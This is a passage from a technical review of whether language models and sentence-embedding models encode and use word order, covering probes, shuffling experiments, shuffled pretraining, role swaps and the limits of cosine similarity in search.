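| Pythia-410m | 24 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 32 | 13 | 14 | 11 |

The peaks lie between a third and three quarters of the way through the models, close to the layers that best predict brain activity. The last layer was always the best at predicting the next word, so skill at next-word prediction doesn't explain the match. The peak locations are approximate, since changing the estimator's settings moved the peak by up to four layers in Pythia-410m.

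High intrinsic dimension is probably a by-product of rich linguistic features and does not itself make a layer useful. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello built random features with a higher intrinsic dimension than the models' best layers, but these features predicted brain activity poorly. A peak in intrinsic dimension suggests which layers to probe first for word order, but only probing can show whether a swap is detectable there.

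### Newer models and broader tests of grammar

Several studies from 2026 probe newer models for grammaticality in general, which bears on bigram shift because most swaps make a sentence ungrammatical. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests linear probes on 25 models using BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other contains an error. BLiMP has 67 datasets, each covering a different grammatical contrast. The probes succeeded on 9 of them for Pythia-14m, the weakest model, and on 63 for Qwen3-14B, the strongest. Model size was the best predictor of the success rate. Probes should therefore detect more kinds of grammatical error in larger models, though larger models don't necessarily keep more information about word order.

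*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tests whether probes for odd sentences detect anything beyond low probability, a question Wu and Ettinger left open. The experimenters trained probes on artificially constructed sentence pairs and tested them on benchmarks with human labels. The probes outperformed a method based on the probability the language model assigned to each sentence, so the models' internal vectors seem to contain some information about grammaticality that their probabilities don't capture as well. The middle layers generally did best. The experimenters chose the best layer using a separate part of the artificial data, which avoids the bias of picking the layer with the highest test score.

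Intermediate layers also have an advantage on practical tasks. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares layers of Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models on multilingual downstream tasks. In all of them, vectors taken from a normalisation step inside an intermediate layer outperformed the final layer's output. The best depth averaged about 60% of the way through the network. These tasks don't test word order, so the best layer for detecting swaps may be different. Still, the results suggest that if a large language model's final layer scores poorly on bigram shift, earlier layers should be tested before concluding that the model fails to register the swap.

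## Whether a model uses the order it encodes

A probe score, such as the one of about 90% for detecting swaps in BERT's averaged vectors, doesn't show whether BERT's predictions depend on word order, or whether a classifier trained on the vectors would use it. For example, a probe could usually recover noun-verb order from InferSent's vectors, yet the inference classifier barely used order in comparisons.

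To find out whether a model uses word order, an experimenter has to change the input or the vectors and see whether the output changes. The experimenter can shuffle the input's words, or remove from the vectors the information that the probe reads.

### What each intervention can show

Shuffling the input works on any model and requires no probe. If the answers change, the output depends on word order, although scrambled text may also disrupt a model because it looks unlike the training text. If the answers stay the same, the model may be ignoring order or inferring the likely order from the words, or the task may not need order.

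The other method, from *Amnesic Probing* (2020), is to erase a property from a representation, pass the altered representation to the rest of the model and measure how the predictions change. In one experiment the property was part of speech, and the altered vectors went to the layer that predicts words. Across the experiments, high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the probed information.

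For information that a linear probe can read, the erasure can work as follows.

1. Train a linear probe. Its weights form a direction a in the space of vectors.
2. Remove from each vector v its component along that direction: v′ = v − ((a·v)/(a·a)) a.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until new probes score at chance.
4. Run the rest of the model, or the downstream classifier, on the altered vectors. As a control, do the same with vectors that have lost an equal number of random directions.

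The toy encoder that added each word's predecessor gave "dog bit man" the average (4, 3) and "man bit dog" the average (3, 4). A probe with the weights (1, −1) separates them by scoring them 1 and −1. Removing that direction turns both vectors into (3.5, 3.5). If a classifier is just as accurate afterwards, it was not relying on the difference.

This procedure leaves behind any information that only a non-linear probe could read. It also removes whatever else lies along the same directions, which is a problem for bigram shift. Wu and Ettinger found that BERT's signal for reordered words partly overlaps with its signal for wrong verb endings. If erasing the swap signal made a classifier worse, the classifier might have relied on a general sign of oddness rather than on word order.

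### Shuffling the input of finished classifiers

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. For six tasks with two possible answers, they selected test examples that the model had answered correctly, with equal numbers of each answer. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Accuracy was therefore 100% before the shuffle, and a model that guessed afterwards would score 50%. In a separate test, they swapped two random nouns instead.

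| Task | Question | Accuracy after full shuffle | Accuracy after noun swap | Sensitivity to full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable? | 50.7% | 71.8% | 0.99 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 75.7% | 85.9% | 0.49 |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 86.9% | 0.34 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 96.5% | 0.32 |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 84.0% | 97.8% | 0.32 |
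| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% | 0.21 |

On five of the six tasks, between 75% and 90% of the correct predictions stayed correct after a full shuffle. These percentages overstate indifference to order, because guessing would keep half of the predictions correct. The sensitivity score corrects for this with the formula (100 − accuracy)/50, which gives 0 if no prediction changes and 1 if accuracy falls to 50%. A score of 0.32 means accuracy fell as much as it would if about a third of the answers were replaced with coin flips.

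The CoLA classifiers detected shuffling almost perfectly. They called almost every shuffled sentence unacceptable, and their score was 50.7% because that answer matches the original label half the time. The classifiers for all six tasks started from the same three pretrained encoders, so these encoders can detect scrambled order when the fine-tuning task rewards it.

Pham and colleagues also looked for the cues that the insensitive classifiers used. They took film reviews that a RoBERTa classifier still labelled correctly in each of five different shuffles, and estimated each word's influence by deleting it and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence. The review was always positive when a dictionary listed its most influential word as positive, such as "thrilling", and was negative 94.4% of the time when the dictionary listed that word as negative.

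On QNLI, they found 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads (components that each compute their own attention weights) that link similar words in the question and the passage, regardless of where the words appear. Turning off these heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while turning off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%. Because this experiment altered the model, it is better evidence of what RoBERTa relies on than any probe score.

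Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, reported similar results, including a drop of only about 4% on QNLI. They also found that shuffling the input changes BERT's token vectors and attention patterns surprisingly little. This is compatible with the high probe scores, since a small change is easy to detect if it is consistent. Hessel and Schofield suggested that where copyright or privacy rules prevent the release of whole documents, researchers could release the documents' words without their order. In three simulated cases, classifiers lost little accuracy with this approach.

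Classifiers may also tolerate shuffling because the order of the words can be inferred from the words alone. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) describes a search for the ordering of a given set of words to which a language model assigns the highest probability. Random shuffling lowered scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but scores fell little or not at all when this search first reordered the shuffled words. A set of words therefore usually determines as much of the order as these tasks need. A classifier might do some of this reconstruction internally, so an answer that stays the same after shuffling doesn't prove that the classifier ignores word order.

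If the tasks depend little on word order, making a model more sensitive to it should help little. Pham and colleagues tested this by first fine-tuning RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two random words swapped, a task close to bigram shift. The model classified about 95% of new sentences correctly. They then fine-tuned it on each task. Sensitivity to shuffling rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2, for example from 0.18 to 0.35 on QNLI. Average accuracy rose by 1 point on RTE and by 0.14 points or less on QNLI, QQP and MRPC, and fell by 0.28 points on SST-2.

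### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

The encoders in these experiments had all learned from ordinary text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) removed word order from the pretraining text. They trained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia after moving every word to a new position within its sentence. In other versions, they moved stretches of two, three or four words and kept the order inside each stretch. One control model was trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so its training text contained no information about which words occur together. Another was trained on ordinary text but had no position encodings.

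They then fine-tuned each model on examples of the practical tasks with the words in their normal order. In one task, PAWS, the model must decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. They also ran two tests without fine-tuning the models. For bigram shift, they used a probe on the final layer. For verb agreement, they checked whether the model gives the correct verb form, singular or plural, a higher probability than the incorrect one when another noun stands between the verb and its subject.

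| Pretraining text | QNLI | SST-2 | PAWS | Bigram shift | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 92.5% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled stretches of four words | 91.7% | 92.5% | 94.3% | 76.1% | 66.9% |
| Shuffled single words | 89.1% | 90.4% | 89.7% | 58.4% | 59.0% |
| Words drawn by frequency | 66.9% | 83.2% | 58.6% | 57.4% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary sentences, no position encodings | 77.6% | 83.2% | 57.2% | not given | not given |

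Shuffling single words before pretraining lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points on the practical tasks scored by accuracy. It lowered the bigram shift score by 23 points, to only a point above that of the model trained on random words. A model can therefore get much worse at detecting swaps while losing little accuracy on practical tasks. Sinha and colleagues concluded that most of RoBERTa's success on such tasks comes from learning which words occur together.

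The comparison is slightly uneven because the models could learn word order during fine-tuning, whereas the bigram shift probe received frozen vectors. To see how much this mattered, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning examples and tested the models on ordered text. Accuracy on QNLI and QQP fell only slightly, so those tasks depend little on word order. The losses were much larger on RTE, CoLA and PAWS, where the models must have been learning to use order from the fine-tuning examples. The model without position encodings could not do this, which explains its 57.2% on PAWS.

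The verb agreement test uses a model's own word probabilities, without a probe or fine-tuning, so the shuffled-text model had no chance to relearn word order. It scored 59.0%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary RoBERTa, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Its pretraining had not taught it something that ordinary RoBERTa uses in its predictions.

*Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) extends the comparison to word analogies. Again, the scores of the models pretrained on shuffled sentences differed slightly from one another, while removing position encodings lowered scores substantially. The paper lists several possible reasons, including that some tasks don't need word order and that some shuffles leave part of it intact, but notes that these explanations have not yet been widely validated.

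### Order that survived the shuffle

Ravishankar and colleagues argued that shuffled pretraining had not removed word order as completely as it seemed. Their linear probe for the order of two words scored 65% to 72% on the model pretrained on shuffled words, compared with just over 80% on ordinary RoBERTa and near chance on a model without position encodings. A linear model that estimated each word's position explained 60% of the variance for the shuffled-text model, 68% for ordinary RoBERTa and 3% for the model without position encodings.

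These results are compatible with the poor bigram shift score, because the word-pair probe needs only the positions of the two words, while the bigram shift task also depends on knowing which word orders are normal.

The shuffled training text also still contained some information about normal order. Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of a rare word stayed in order, which rewarded the model for learning what neighbouring positions mean. In short sentences, some words also stayed next to their original neighbours by chance.

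Sentence length provided a subtler cue, because some words are more common in short sentences. "Thank", for example, is common in the short sentence "thank you", so a word can indicate how far away the end of the sentence is. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this with two small models trained on randomly drawn words. The learned position encodings showed no pattern when all sentences had the same word frequencies, but the encodings of different positions became correlated in a regular way when short and long sentences had different frequencies.

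They also fine-tuned the large models on harder tasks. On two of these, the shuffled-text model scored only 1.75 points below ordinary RoBERTa on average, a gap similar to the one on GLUE. On the others, the average gap was 8.1 points. On ReCoRD, where the model fills in a name missing from a statement about a news article, the score fell from 73.5 to 61.1. On WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two candidates a pronoun or gap refers to, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, a drop of more than half of ordinary RoBERTa's margin over guessing.

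Tests of this kind use sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Either man could have explained a theory to the other, so only the word order shows that Sid did, and therefore that "he" refers to Sid. ReCoRD and WinoGrande were also filtered to remove examples that simple word associations could solve. Fine-tuning on ordered text did not close these gaps, so pretraining on ordered text matters for some tasks.

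A more recent result on the same shuffled-text model is harder to trust. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used a structural probe, a linear map that places words close together if they are close in the sentence's grammatical tree. Connecting the nearest words gives a predicted tree. The probe recovered 81.5% of the true connections from BERT's vectors, but only 9.3% from those of the shuffled-text RoBERTa. Sinha and colleagues had reported 57% on the same collection of parsed newspaper text with a linear parsing probe, and 79% with a non-linear one.

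The 9.3% score is about what random trees would achieve. A tree over n words has n − 1 connections out of n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a random tree contains any given connection with probability 2/n, or 9.1% for a 22-word sentence. But many grammatical connections join neighbouring words, and Ravishankar and colleagues could read word positions from this model fairly well, so a structural probe that captured position alone should have beaten chance easily. The score also hardly varied between layers, ranging from 8.4% to 9.3%. A technical fault, such as a mismatch between words and their vectors, would produce the same pattern, so the result needs repeating before anyone treats it as proof that the model encodes no grammar. Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge that even for ordinary models, where the probe scores highly, nobody has yet shown that the models use the structure it finds.

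### When word meaning does not settle the roles

In most sentences, readers can guess who did what from the words alone, without their order. Given only "chef", "onion" and "chopped", a reader will assume the chef did the chopping. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore separated ordinary cases from sentences where a noun has an unexpected role. They trained their subject-object probes on BERT's vectors for 864 nouns in each role, and repeated the experiment on GPT-2, a left-to-right language model. A noun counted as typical in its role if a probe could predict that role from the word's fixed vector, before any context.

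Accuracy was high in every layer for nouns in their usual role. For nouns in an unusual role, predictions from the early layers mostly matched the noun's usual role, and the correct role became readable only in later layers. Nouns in their usual role are far more common, so an average over all sentences hides this change and makes word order look irrelevant in every layer.

The role swap tests order more directly, because "the chef chopped the onion" and "the onion chopped the chef" contain the same words. In BERT's higher layers, the probes classified words like "onion" as objects in the original sentences and as subjects in the swapped ones, with high accuracy in both. The probes were trained only on unaltered sentences, so they could not have learned to recognise swaps, and BERT must have used word order to compute its later vectors for these words. The experiment doesn't test whether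 this affects BERT's predictions or a pooled sentence vector.

This resolves the apparent conflict with the shuffling experiments. An encoder can register a swap, and even compute different roles from it, while a classifier built on that encoder gives the same answer because the words alone determine it. Suppose a share r of the examples in a balanced two-way test require word order, and the words alone determine the answers to the rest. A model that always used order correctly when needed would score 1 − r/2 after a full shuffle, and its sensitivity on Pham and colleagues' scale would be r. QNLI's score of 0.21 could come from such a model on a test where about a fifth of the examples need order, or from a model that makes less use of order on a test where more of them do. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examples whose answers depend on order, such as role swaps.

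### Predicting a missing word in scrambled text

Masked-word prediction, which is how BERT-style models are trained, depends on word order far more than the GLUE tasks do. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) hid one content word in each of about 300 sentences per language, changed the word order, and checked whether the model predicted the hidden word exactly. They tested two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, without fine-tuning. The table gives the results for XLM-R. In the third column, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs change places while the other words stay in place. In the fourth, words change places with their grammatical dependents, such as a verb with its object.

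| Language | Intact | Content words shuffled | Grammatically linked words swapped | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3% | 16.6% | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| German | 33.8% | 19.5% | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| Spanish | 33.8% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 1.3% |
| Russian | 29.3% | 14.7% | 7.8% | 1.3% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 2.5% |

Across both models and all five languages, a full shuffle removed between 91% and 98% of the original accuracy. Unlike the GLUE results, this shows that the models' own predictions depend heavily on order. A single word can be enough to tell whether a film review is positive, but which word fits a gap depends on the words next to it.

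The size of the drop still needs careful interpretation, because the gap moves along with the other words and a different kind of word often fits its new position. People might also do badly on scrambled text, but the study didn't test them. Feldman and colleagues point out that scrambling also makes the text unnatural, and that the results may not predict how fine-tuned models behave.

Russian's case endings did not protect it from the full shuffle. But free word order in Russian still keeps prepositions with their nouns and phrases mostly together, while a full shuffle breaks them up. The larger drops for grammatically linked words are also not clear evidence that these links matter most, because in English that alteration moved 46% of the words and the content-word shuffle moved only 16%.

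### Moved words in large language models

Large language models tolerate small changes in word order well. In *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, Han and Ji (2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about research papers, with some of the tokens moved by up to five positions. Accuracy was 42.5% on the original text, 42.3% with 5% of the tokens moved, 41.4% with 10% and 37.4% with 50%.

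They also changed only the position information inside the attention layers, without changing the text. Disturbing it for half of the tokens lowered accuracy to 37.2%, almost the same as when they moved half of the tokens in the text. The model therefore uses position to answer, but most answers do not require exact positions.

Han and Ji's explanation concerns the score that determines how much attention one token gives another. In principle, this score could combine distance and content in any way. In the models they examined, it was close to a sum:

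score ≈ f(query, distance) + g(query, content).

The query is the vector of the token that is gathering information. Sums of this form had a correlation of 0.959 with the actual scores. Suppose, as an invented example, that f falls by 0.1 for each extra position. Moving a relevant word three positions further away then multiplies its attention weight by e^(−0.3), or 0.74, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The word counts for somewhat less, but its content matches the query as well as before. A model could therefore plausibly tolerate small moves, but it wouldn't necessarily miss a role swap, because even small changes in attention can add up over many layers.

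### Restoring the original order

A model may understand scrambled text but be unable to put it back in order. This is hard to test with full sentences, because the same words can often form several good ones. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order. In its benchmark, OrderProbe, a model receives all 23 incorrect orders of each expression and must give the original and its meaning.

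Twelve language models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions when they answered directly, compared with about 4% expected from choosing at random among the other 23 orders. People restored between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the script. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first helped most of them and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62%, but lowered the score of one small model. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

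The models often explained an expression's meaning plausibly but gave the wrong order. Chinese characters carry meaning individually, which probably helps. The average restoration rate was 25% for simplified Chinese but under 6% for Korean, whose written syllables are much less informative on their own. A correct explanation of scrambled text is therefore weak evidence that a model has recovered the order.

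Restoring word order is also a different ability from using an order that is present in the input. OrderProbe withholds the correct order and tests whether the model can infer it, with help from memory of the expression. In a role-swap test, the order is given, and the model has to follow it even when the sentence describes something unlikely, such as an onion chopping a chef.

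## What current embedding models keep, and what similarity scores hide

Search engines don't run a probe on each sentence vector. They compare two vectors with a single number, usually cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

The dot product x · y multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖x‖ is the norm of x. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

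The toy encoder's averages for "dog bit man" and "man bit dog", (4, 3) and (3, 4), have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A search engine would treat the two sentences as near copies, although a linear probe separates them without error. A high similarity score from a real embedding model, a sentence encoder trained for comparing texts, likewise doesn't show whether its vectors keep word order.

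### Scores for shuffled and role-swapped sentences

Jina AI, which develops embedding models, compared "Berlin is the capital of Germany" with "the Germany Berlin is capital of". Its model jina-embeddings-v3 gave the pair a similarity of 0.9295. "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" scored 0.9884, which is a serious problem for travel search.

The embedding model BGE-base uses the vector of the special first token instead of an average, yet it still gave the Berlin sentences a similarity score of 0.9304, so averaging isn't the main cause of the high scores. Among three BGE models with 33 million to 335 million parameters, the larger ones were only slightly more sensitive to shuffling.

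Jina AI suspects that contrastive training makes embedding models less sensitive to word order. This training pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of non-matching texts apart. Non-matching texts usually contain different words, so a model can learn to separate them without using order. *SOL* (2026), which measures the distance between two collections of texts, offers some indirect support. For four general language models, the distance grew steadily as more words were shuffled, and shuffling had about as much effect as inserting meaningless markers at the same rate. For at least one dedicated text encoder, shuffling had a much smaller effect than inserting markers. A direct test would compare the same model before and after contrastive training.

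Jina AI also reports that similarity falls with length, from an average of 0.947 for shuffled sentences of 3 tokens to 0.874 for those of 30. It suggests that this is because words in longer sentences move further. But its longer shuffled examples also contain new words, which could account for some of the fall. The "shuffled" version of one 22-word sentence has 30 words, with additions such as "through", "across" and "now".

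A score of 0.93 also means different things for different models. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, averaged the similarity of random pairs of Reddit comments. The average was 0.924 for DeBERTa, a BERT-style model not trained for sentence similarity, so 0.93 is an ordinary score for two unrelated texts in that model. The average was 0.520 for the same BGE-base model and 0.111 for mpnet.

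Scores start this high because the vectors share a common component. Suppose every vector of norm 1 has the form

x = √b m + √(1 − b) u,

where m is a direction common to all texts and u, at right angles to m, is specific to one text. Two such vectors have the similarity b + (1 − b) cos(u, u′). If the specific parts of unrelated texts are at right angles on average, b is the similarity of random pairs. For BGE-base, b = 0.52, and solving 0.93 = 0.52 + 0.48 cos(u, u′) gives cos(u, u′) = 0.85. The shuffled Berlin sentence therefore remains close to the original even after allowing for the common component.

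The comparison texts should match the test sentences in length. Using BGE-base, Liu and Shu measured an average similarity of 0.452 for comments cut to 10 words and 0.612 for the same comments at 150 words. They also found that subtracting the common component and rescaling the vectors can reverse a real effect, so reporting the raw score alongside the baseline for unrelated texts is safer.

### What similarity benchmarks reward

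An earlier benchmark tested whether similarity scores follow meaning when word order changes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Text Embedding Models Understand Syntax?*, had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from six datasets and judge how similar in meaning each pair was. One part of the benchmark covers relations between concepts, with changes such as "Tom likes Taylor Swift" to "Taylor Swift likes Tom". The other covers changes in structure that keep the meaning, such as from active to passive.

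For 12 versions of five embedding models, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and ChatGPT's judgements averaged 0.20 to 0.42 on relations and 0.13 to 0.23 on structure. A version of Sentence-T5 did best on both. These correlations are low, but ChatGPT's labels are a weak standard. Its judgements had a 0.84 correlation with people's on an ordinary similarity dataset, but that doesn't show they were as good on role swaps. The figures are also uncertain because the paper's text gives higher averages than its table.

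Ordinary similarity benchmarks can give higher scores to a method that makes word order harder to recover. *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes text vectors from language models without further training. It prompts the model to express a sentence in one word and uses the last token's vector. It then does the same with the words in reverse order, using a prompt that says the sentence is reversed, and averages the two vectors. With LLaMA-2-7B, this raised the average score on seven similarity datasets by 2.6 to 3.9 points, depending on the prompt.

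"Dog bites man" read backwards is "man bites dog". If the model responded to both prompts in the same way, averaging the forward and reversed vectors would give the same result for both sentences, because each average would combine the same two vectors. The averages can differ only because one prompt says that its text is reversed. Lin and colleagues didn't test role swaps, so we don't know how much word-order information is lost, but the gain on the benchmarks isn't evidence that the vectors preserve word order.

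Word order did affect how useful their vectors were. Vectors from reversed text alone performed worse than those from normal text but much better than those from randomly shuffled text. Reversal keeps neighbouring words together, and the prompt includes instructions for reading the reversed text.

### Graded shuffles of T5 and BERT

Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, shuffled blocks of eight, four, two and finally single words, and measured how the similarity between the averaged vectors before and after changed as the shuffling became more severe. Similarity changed most clearly for T5 and BERT, which are general language models without the contrastive training of a typical embedding model.

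| Averaged vectors | Blocks of eight words | Single words |
|---|---|---|
| T5, vectors in context | 0.906 | 0.729 |
| BERT, vectors in context | 0.890 | 0.724 |
| T5, fixed token vectors | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |

Averaging fixed word vectors gives the same result in every order, so the similarity between a text and its shuffled version should be exactly 1. Du and Ma take the nearly flat last row as a sign of a bag of words, but a score of 0.90 means something besides order differed between the texts. One possible cause is cutting texts to a fixed length after shuffling, which would leave different words in the two versions at every block size.

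The same fault could have lowered the scores in the first two rows. With eight-word blocks, those scores are at most about 0.01 below the fixed-vector baseline, so they are weak evidence of sensitivity to word order. The further drop of about 0.17 as the blocks shrink to single words is better evidence, because the baseline hardly changes.

When Du and Ma also reduced T5's vectors to the 32 directions in which the vectors vary most, the similarity between intact and fully shuffled text rose from 0.777 to 0.966. Those directions therefore seem to hold little information about word order, although some of the rise may have occurred because discarding directions can make even unrelated texts look more alike. If the information about order is in directions with little variation, cosine similarity will give it little weight, but a probe can learn to weight those directions heavily.

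Word order has a stronger effect on the pattern of similarities across many sentences. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far two language models agree about which sentences resemble each other. Agreement was 0.47 when both models received intact sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases instead, and 0.22 when one received the same words scrambled. With a plain list of words, it was 0.21.

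In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the intact ones better than paraphrases did. In deeper layers, paraphrases moved closer to the intact sentences and matched them better than the scrambled versions did. The first layer seems to reflect mainly which words are present, and later layers depend more on how they are arranged.

### What a similarity of 0.93 leaves open

Suppose an intact sentence and its altered version have vectors of norm 1 that differ in only one coordinate, which is +a for the intact sentence and −a for the altered one.

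1. The squares of all the other coordinates add up to 1 − a².
2. The other coordinates are the same in both vectors, so they contribute 1 − a² to the dot product.
3. The remaining coordinate contributes (+a)(−a) = −a².
4. The cosine similarity is therefore 1 − 2a².

For the Berlin sentences, 1 − 2a² = 0.9295, so a is about 0.19. A linear probe can use this coordinate alone, classifying a sentence as "altered" whenever it is negative. If every sentence pair differed in this way, the probe would always be right, even with a similarity of 0.93 within each pair.

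Real vectors also vary for reasons unrelated to word order. If this variation adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the coordinate, the probe is right more than 99.9% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1 it is right about 97% of the time, and with 0.19 about 84%. Whether a coordinate of 0.19 counts as large therefore depends on the noise. In a vector of norm 1 with 1,024 coordinates, a typical coordinate has a size of 1/√1,024, or about 0.03.

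The example assumes that alteration moves every sentence's vector in the same direction. If each vector moved in its own random direction, the similarity could still be 0.93, but a linear probe would have no common difference to learn. A probe can therefore score anywhere from chance to perfect when similarity is high. An original sentence and its altered version are impossible for any classifier to tell apart only if their vectors are exactly equal.

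Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to what a probe can extract from a vector. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, represented each sentence in two ways, as the average of its token vectors and as the vector of the special first token. In ELECTRA and DeBERTa, two BERT-style models, these vectors were almost at right angles, but linear probes performed about equally well on both across a benchmark of 216 language tasks. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were very similar, but probe performance on them differed much more.

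Nastase and Merlo then trained a small network to recognise a sentence's pattern of phrases, using 4,004 sentences with 14 patterns. For ELECTRA, a network trained on one kind of vector also worked on the other, despite the low cosine similarity between them. The two kinds of vector must therefore store some of the relevant information in the same way. This rules out the general assumption that cosine similarity shows whether two vectors support the same predictions. The experiment doesn't measure how well either vector records a swap, because it compares two representations of the same sentence.

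A probe's ability to recover word order doesn't help a search engine that ranks only by cosine similarity. For a query about flights from Berlin to Amsterdam, the engine will rank "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" above a correct paraphrase if its vector is closer to the query's. The relevant test is whether paraphrases score higher than altered sentences, which a single similarity score, such as 0.93, can't show.

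### Training encoders to separate altered sentences

As a remedy, Jina AI proposes including altered sentences in contrastive training. Each example has three texts: a sentence such as "The river flows from the mountains to the sea", a paraphrase that the model should place near it, and an altered version, "The river flows from the sea to the mountains", that the model should push away. The company fine-tuned two models on about 11,000 examples, but 10,000 of them concerned negation, so word order was only a small part of the training.

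Five minutes of fine-tuning lowered the average similarity between 20-token sentences and their shuffled versions from 0.916 to 0.815 in jina-embeddings-v2 and from 0.901 to 0.879 in BGE-base. The similarity between "Coffee tastes better than tea" and "Tea tastes better than coffee" fell from 0.946 to 0.876 in the Jina model and from 0.972 to 0.903 in BGE-base.

Lower scores for altered sentences are useful only if scores for paraphrases fall less and the model still finds relevant documents. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) tested how training on altered sentences affects search. The researchers fine-tuned four encoders in two ways. The standard version learned from 100,000 examples from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries and answers. The other learned from a mixture in which 19% of the examples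 contained altered sentences.

Each alteration changed a negation, changed the order of words or which word a modifier belonged to, or reversed a spatial relation. The researchers made 9,940 pairs of each kind and kept a fifth of all pairs for testing. They trained the model to place each original sentence close to an exact copy of itself and away from the altered version.

They then measured search quality on NanoBEIR, a set of small search tests from several fields, without training on those fields. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

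| Encoder | Standard training | With altered sentences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

The largest encoder went from best to worst. The share of queries with a relevant document in first place also fell, by 12% to 13% for the three small encoders and by 44% for the largest. Variation between training runs was far too small to explain these losses.

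After standard training, sentences with changed negation or order scored about as high as genuine matches, and reversed spatial relations scored close to 1. Training with altered sentences clearly lowered the scores for negation and spatial relations. It also lowered the average score for order and modifiers, but those scores still overlapped heavily with those of other kinds of pairs.

Sensitivity to order may not have caused the loss in search quality. The training mixed three kinds of alteration, so the share of the loss due to order is unknown. Both versions also trained for the same amount of time, so the mixed version spent less of it on search examples. And the added examples trained the encoder to place each text near an exact copy of itself, which could have taught it to favour literal matches over relevant ones.

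A control with the same number of added examples, each containing an exact copy and an unrelated sentence, would separate the effect of the format from that of the alterations. Varying the 19% share would show whether a smaller one gives a better balance between order sensitivity and search quality. Without these tests, the result is good evidence that this recipe harms search, but weaker evidence that making an encoder sensitive to word order always does.

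### The geometric argument and what it leaves out

Ralev and colleagues expected the loss because of a theoretical argument in *Is CLIP ideal? No. Can we fix it? Yes!* by Raphi Kang, Yue Song and colleagues (2025). CLIP is a model that places images and texts in one vector space. According to Ralev and colleagues, the argument shows that such a space can't meet several reasonable demands at once if vectors are compared only by cosine similarity.

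One demand is that a combination of concepts stay close to each of its parts, so that a text about a dog and a man is near both "dog" and "man". Let u₁ and u₂ be the vectors of the two parts, each with norm 1, and let v be the vector of the combination, also with norm 1. Its total similarity to the parts is

v · u₁ + v · u₂ = v · (u₁ + u₂),

which is largest when v points in the direction of u₁ + u₂. That sum is the same in either order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have the same ideal vector.

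Ralev and colleagues adapt the argument to text under three assumptions.

- Each sentence has one vector, scaled to norm 1.
- The decision depends only on the cosine similarity between two such vectors.
- The comparison has no access to the separate tokens.

They argue that if the encoder also keeps combinations close to their parts, some altered sentences can't be separated from paraphrases by a fixed margin in cosine similarity. They state this as an informal theorem and rely on the earlier work for the proofs, so the result is less firmly established for sentences than for the idealised CLIP space.

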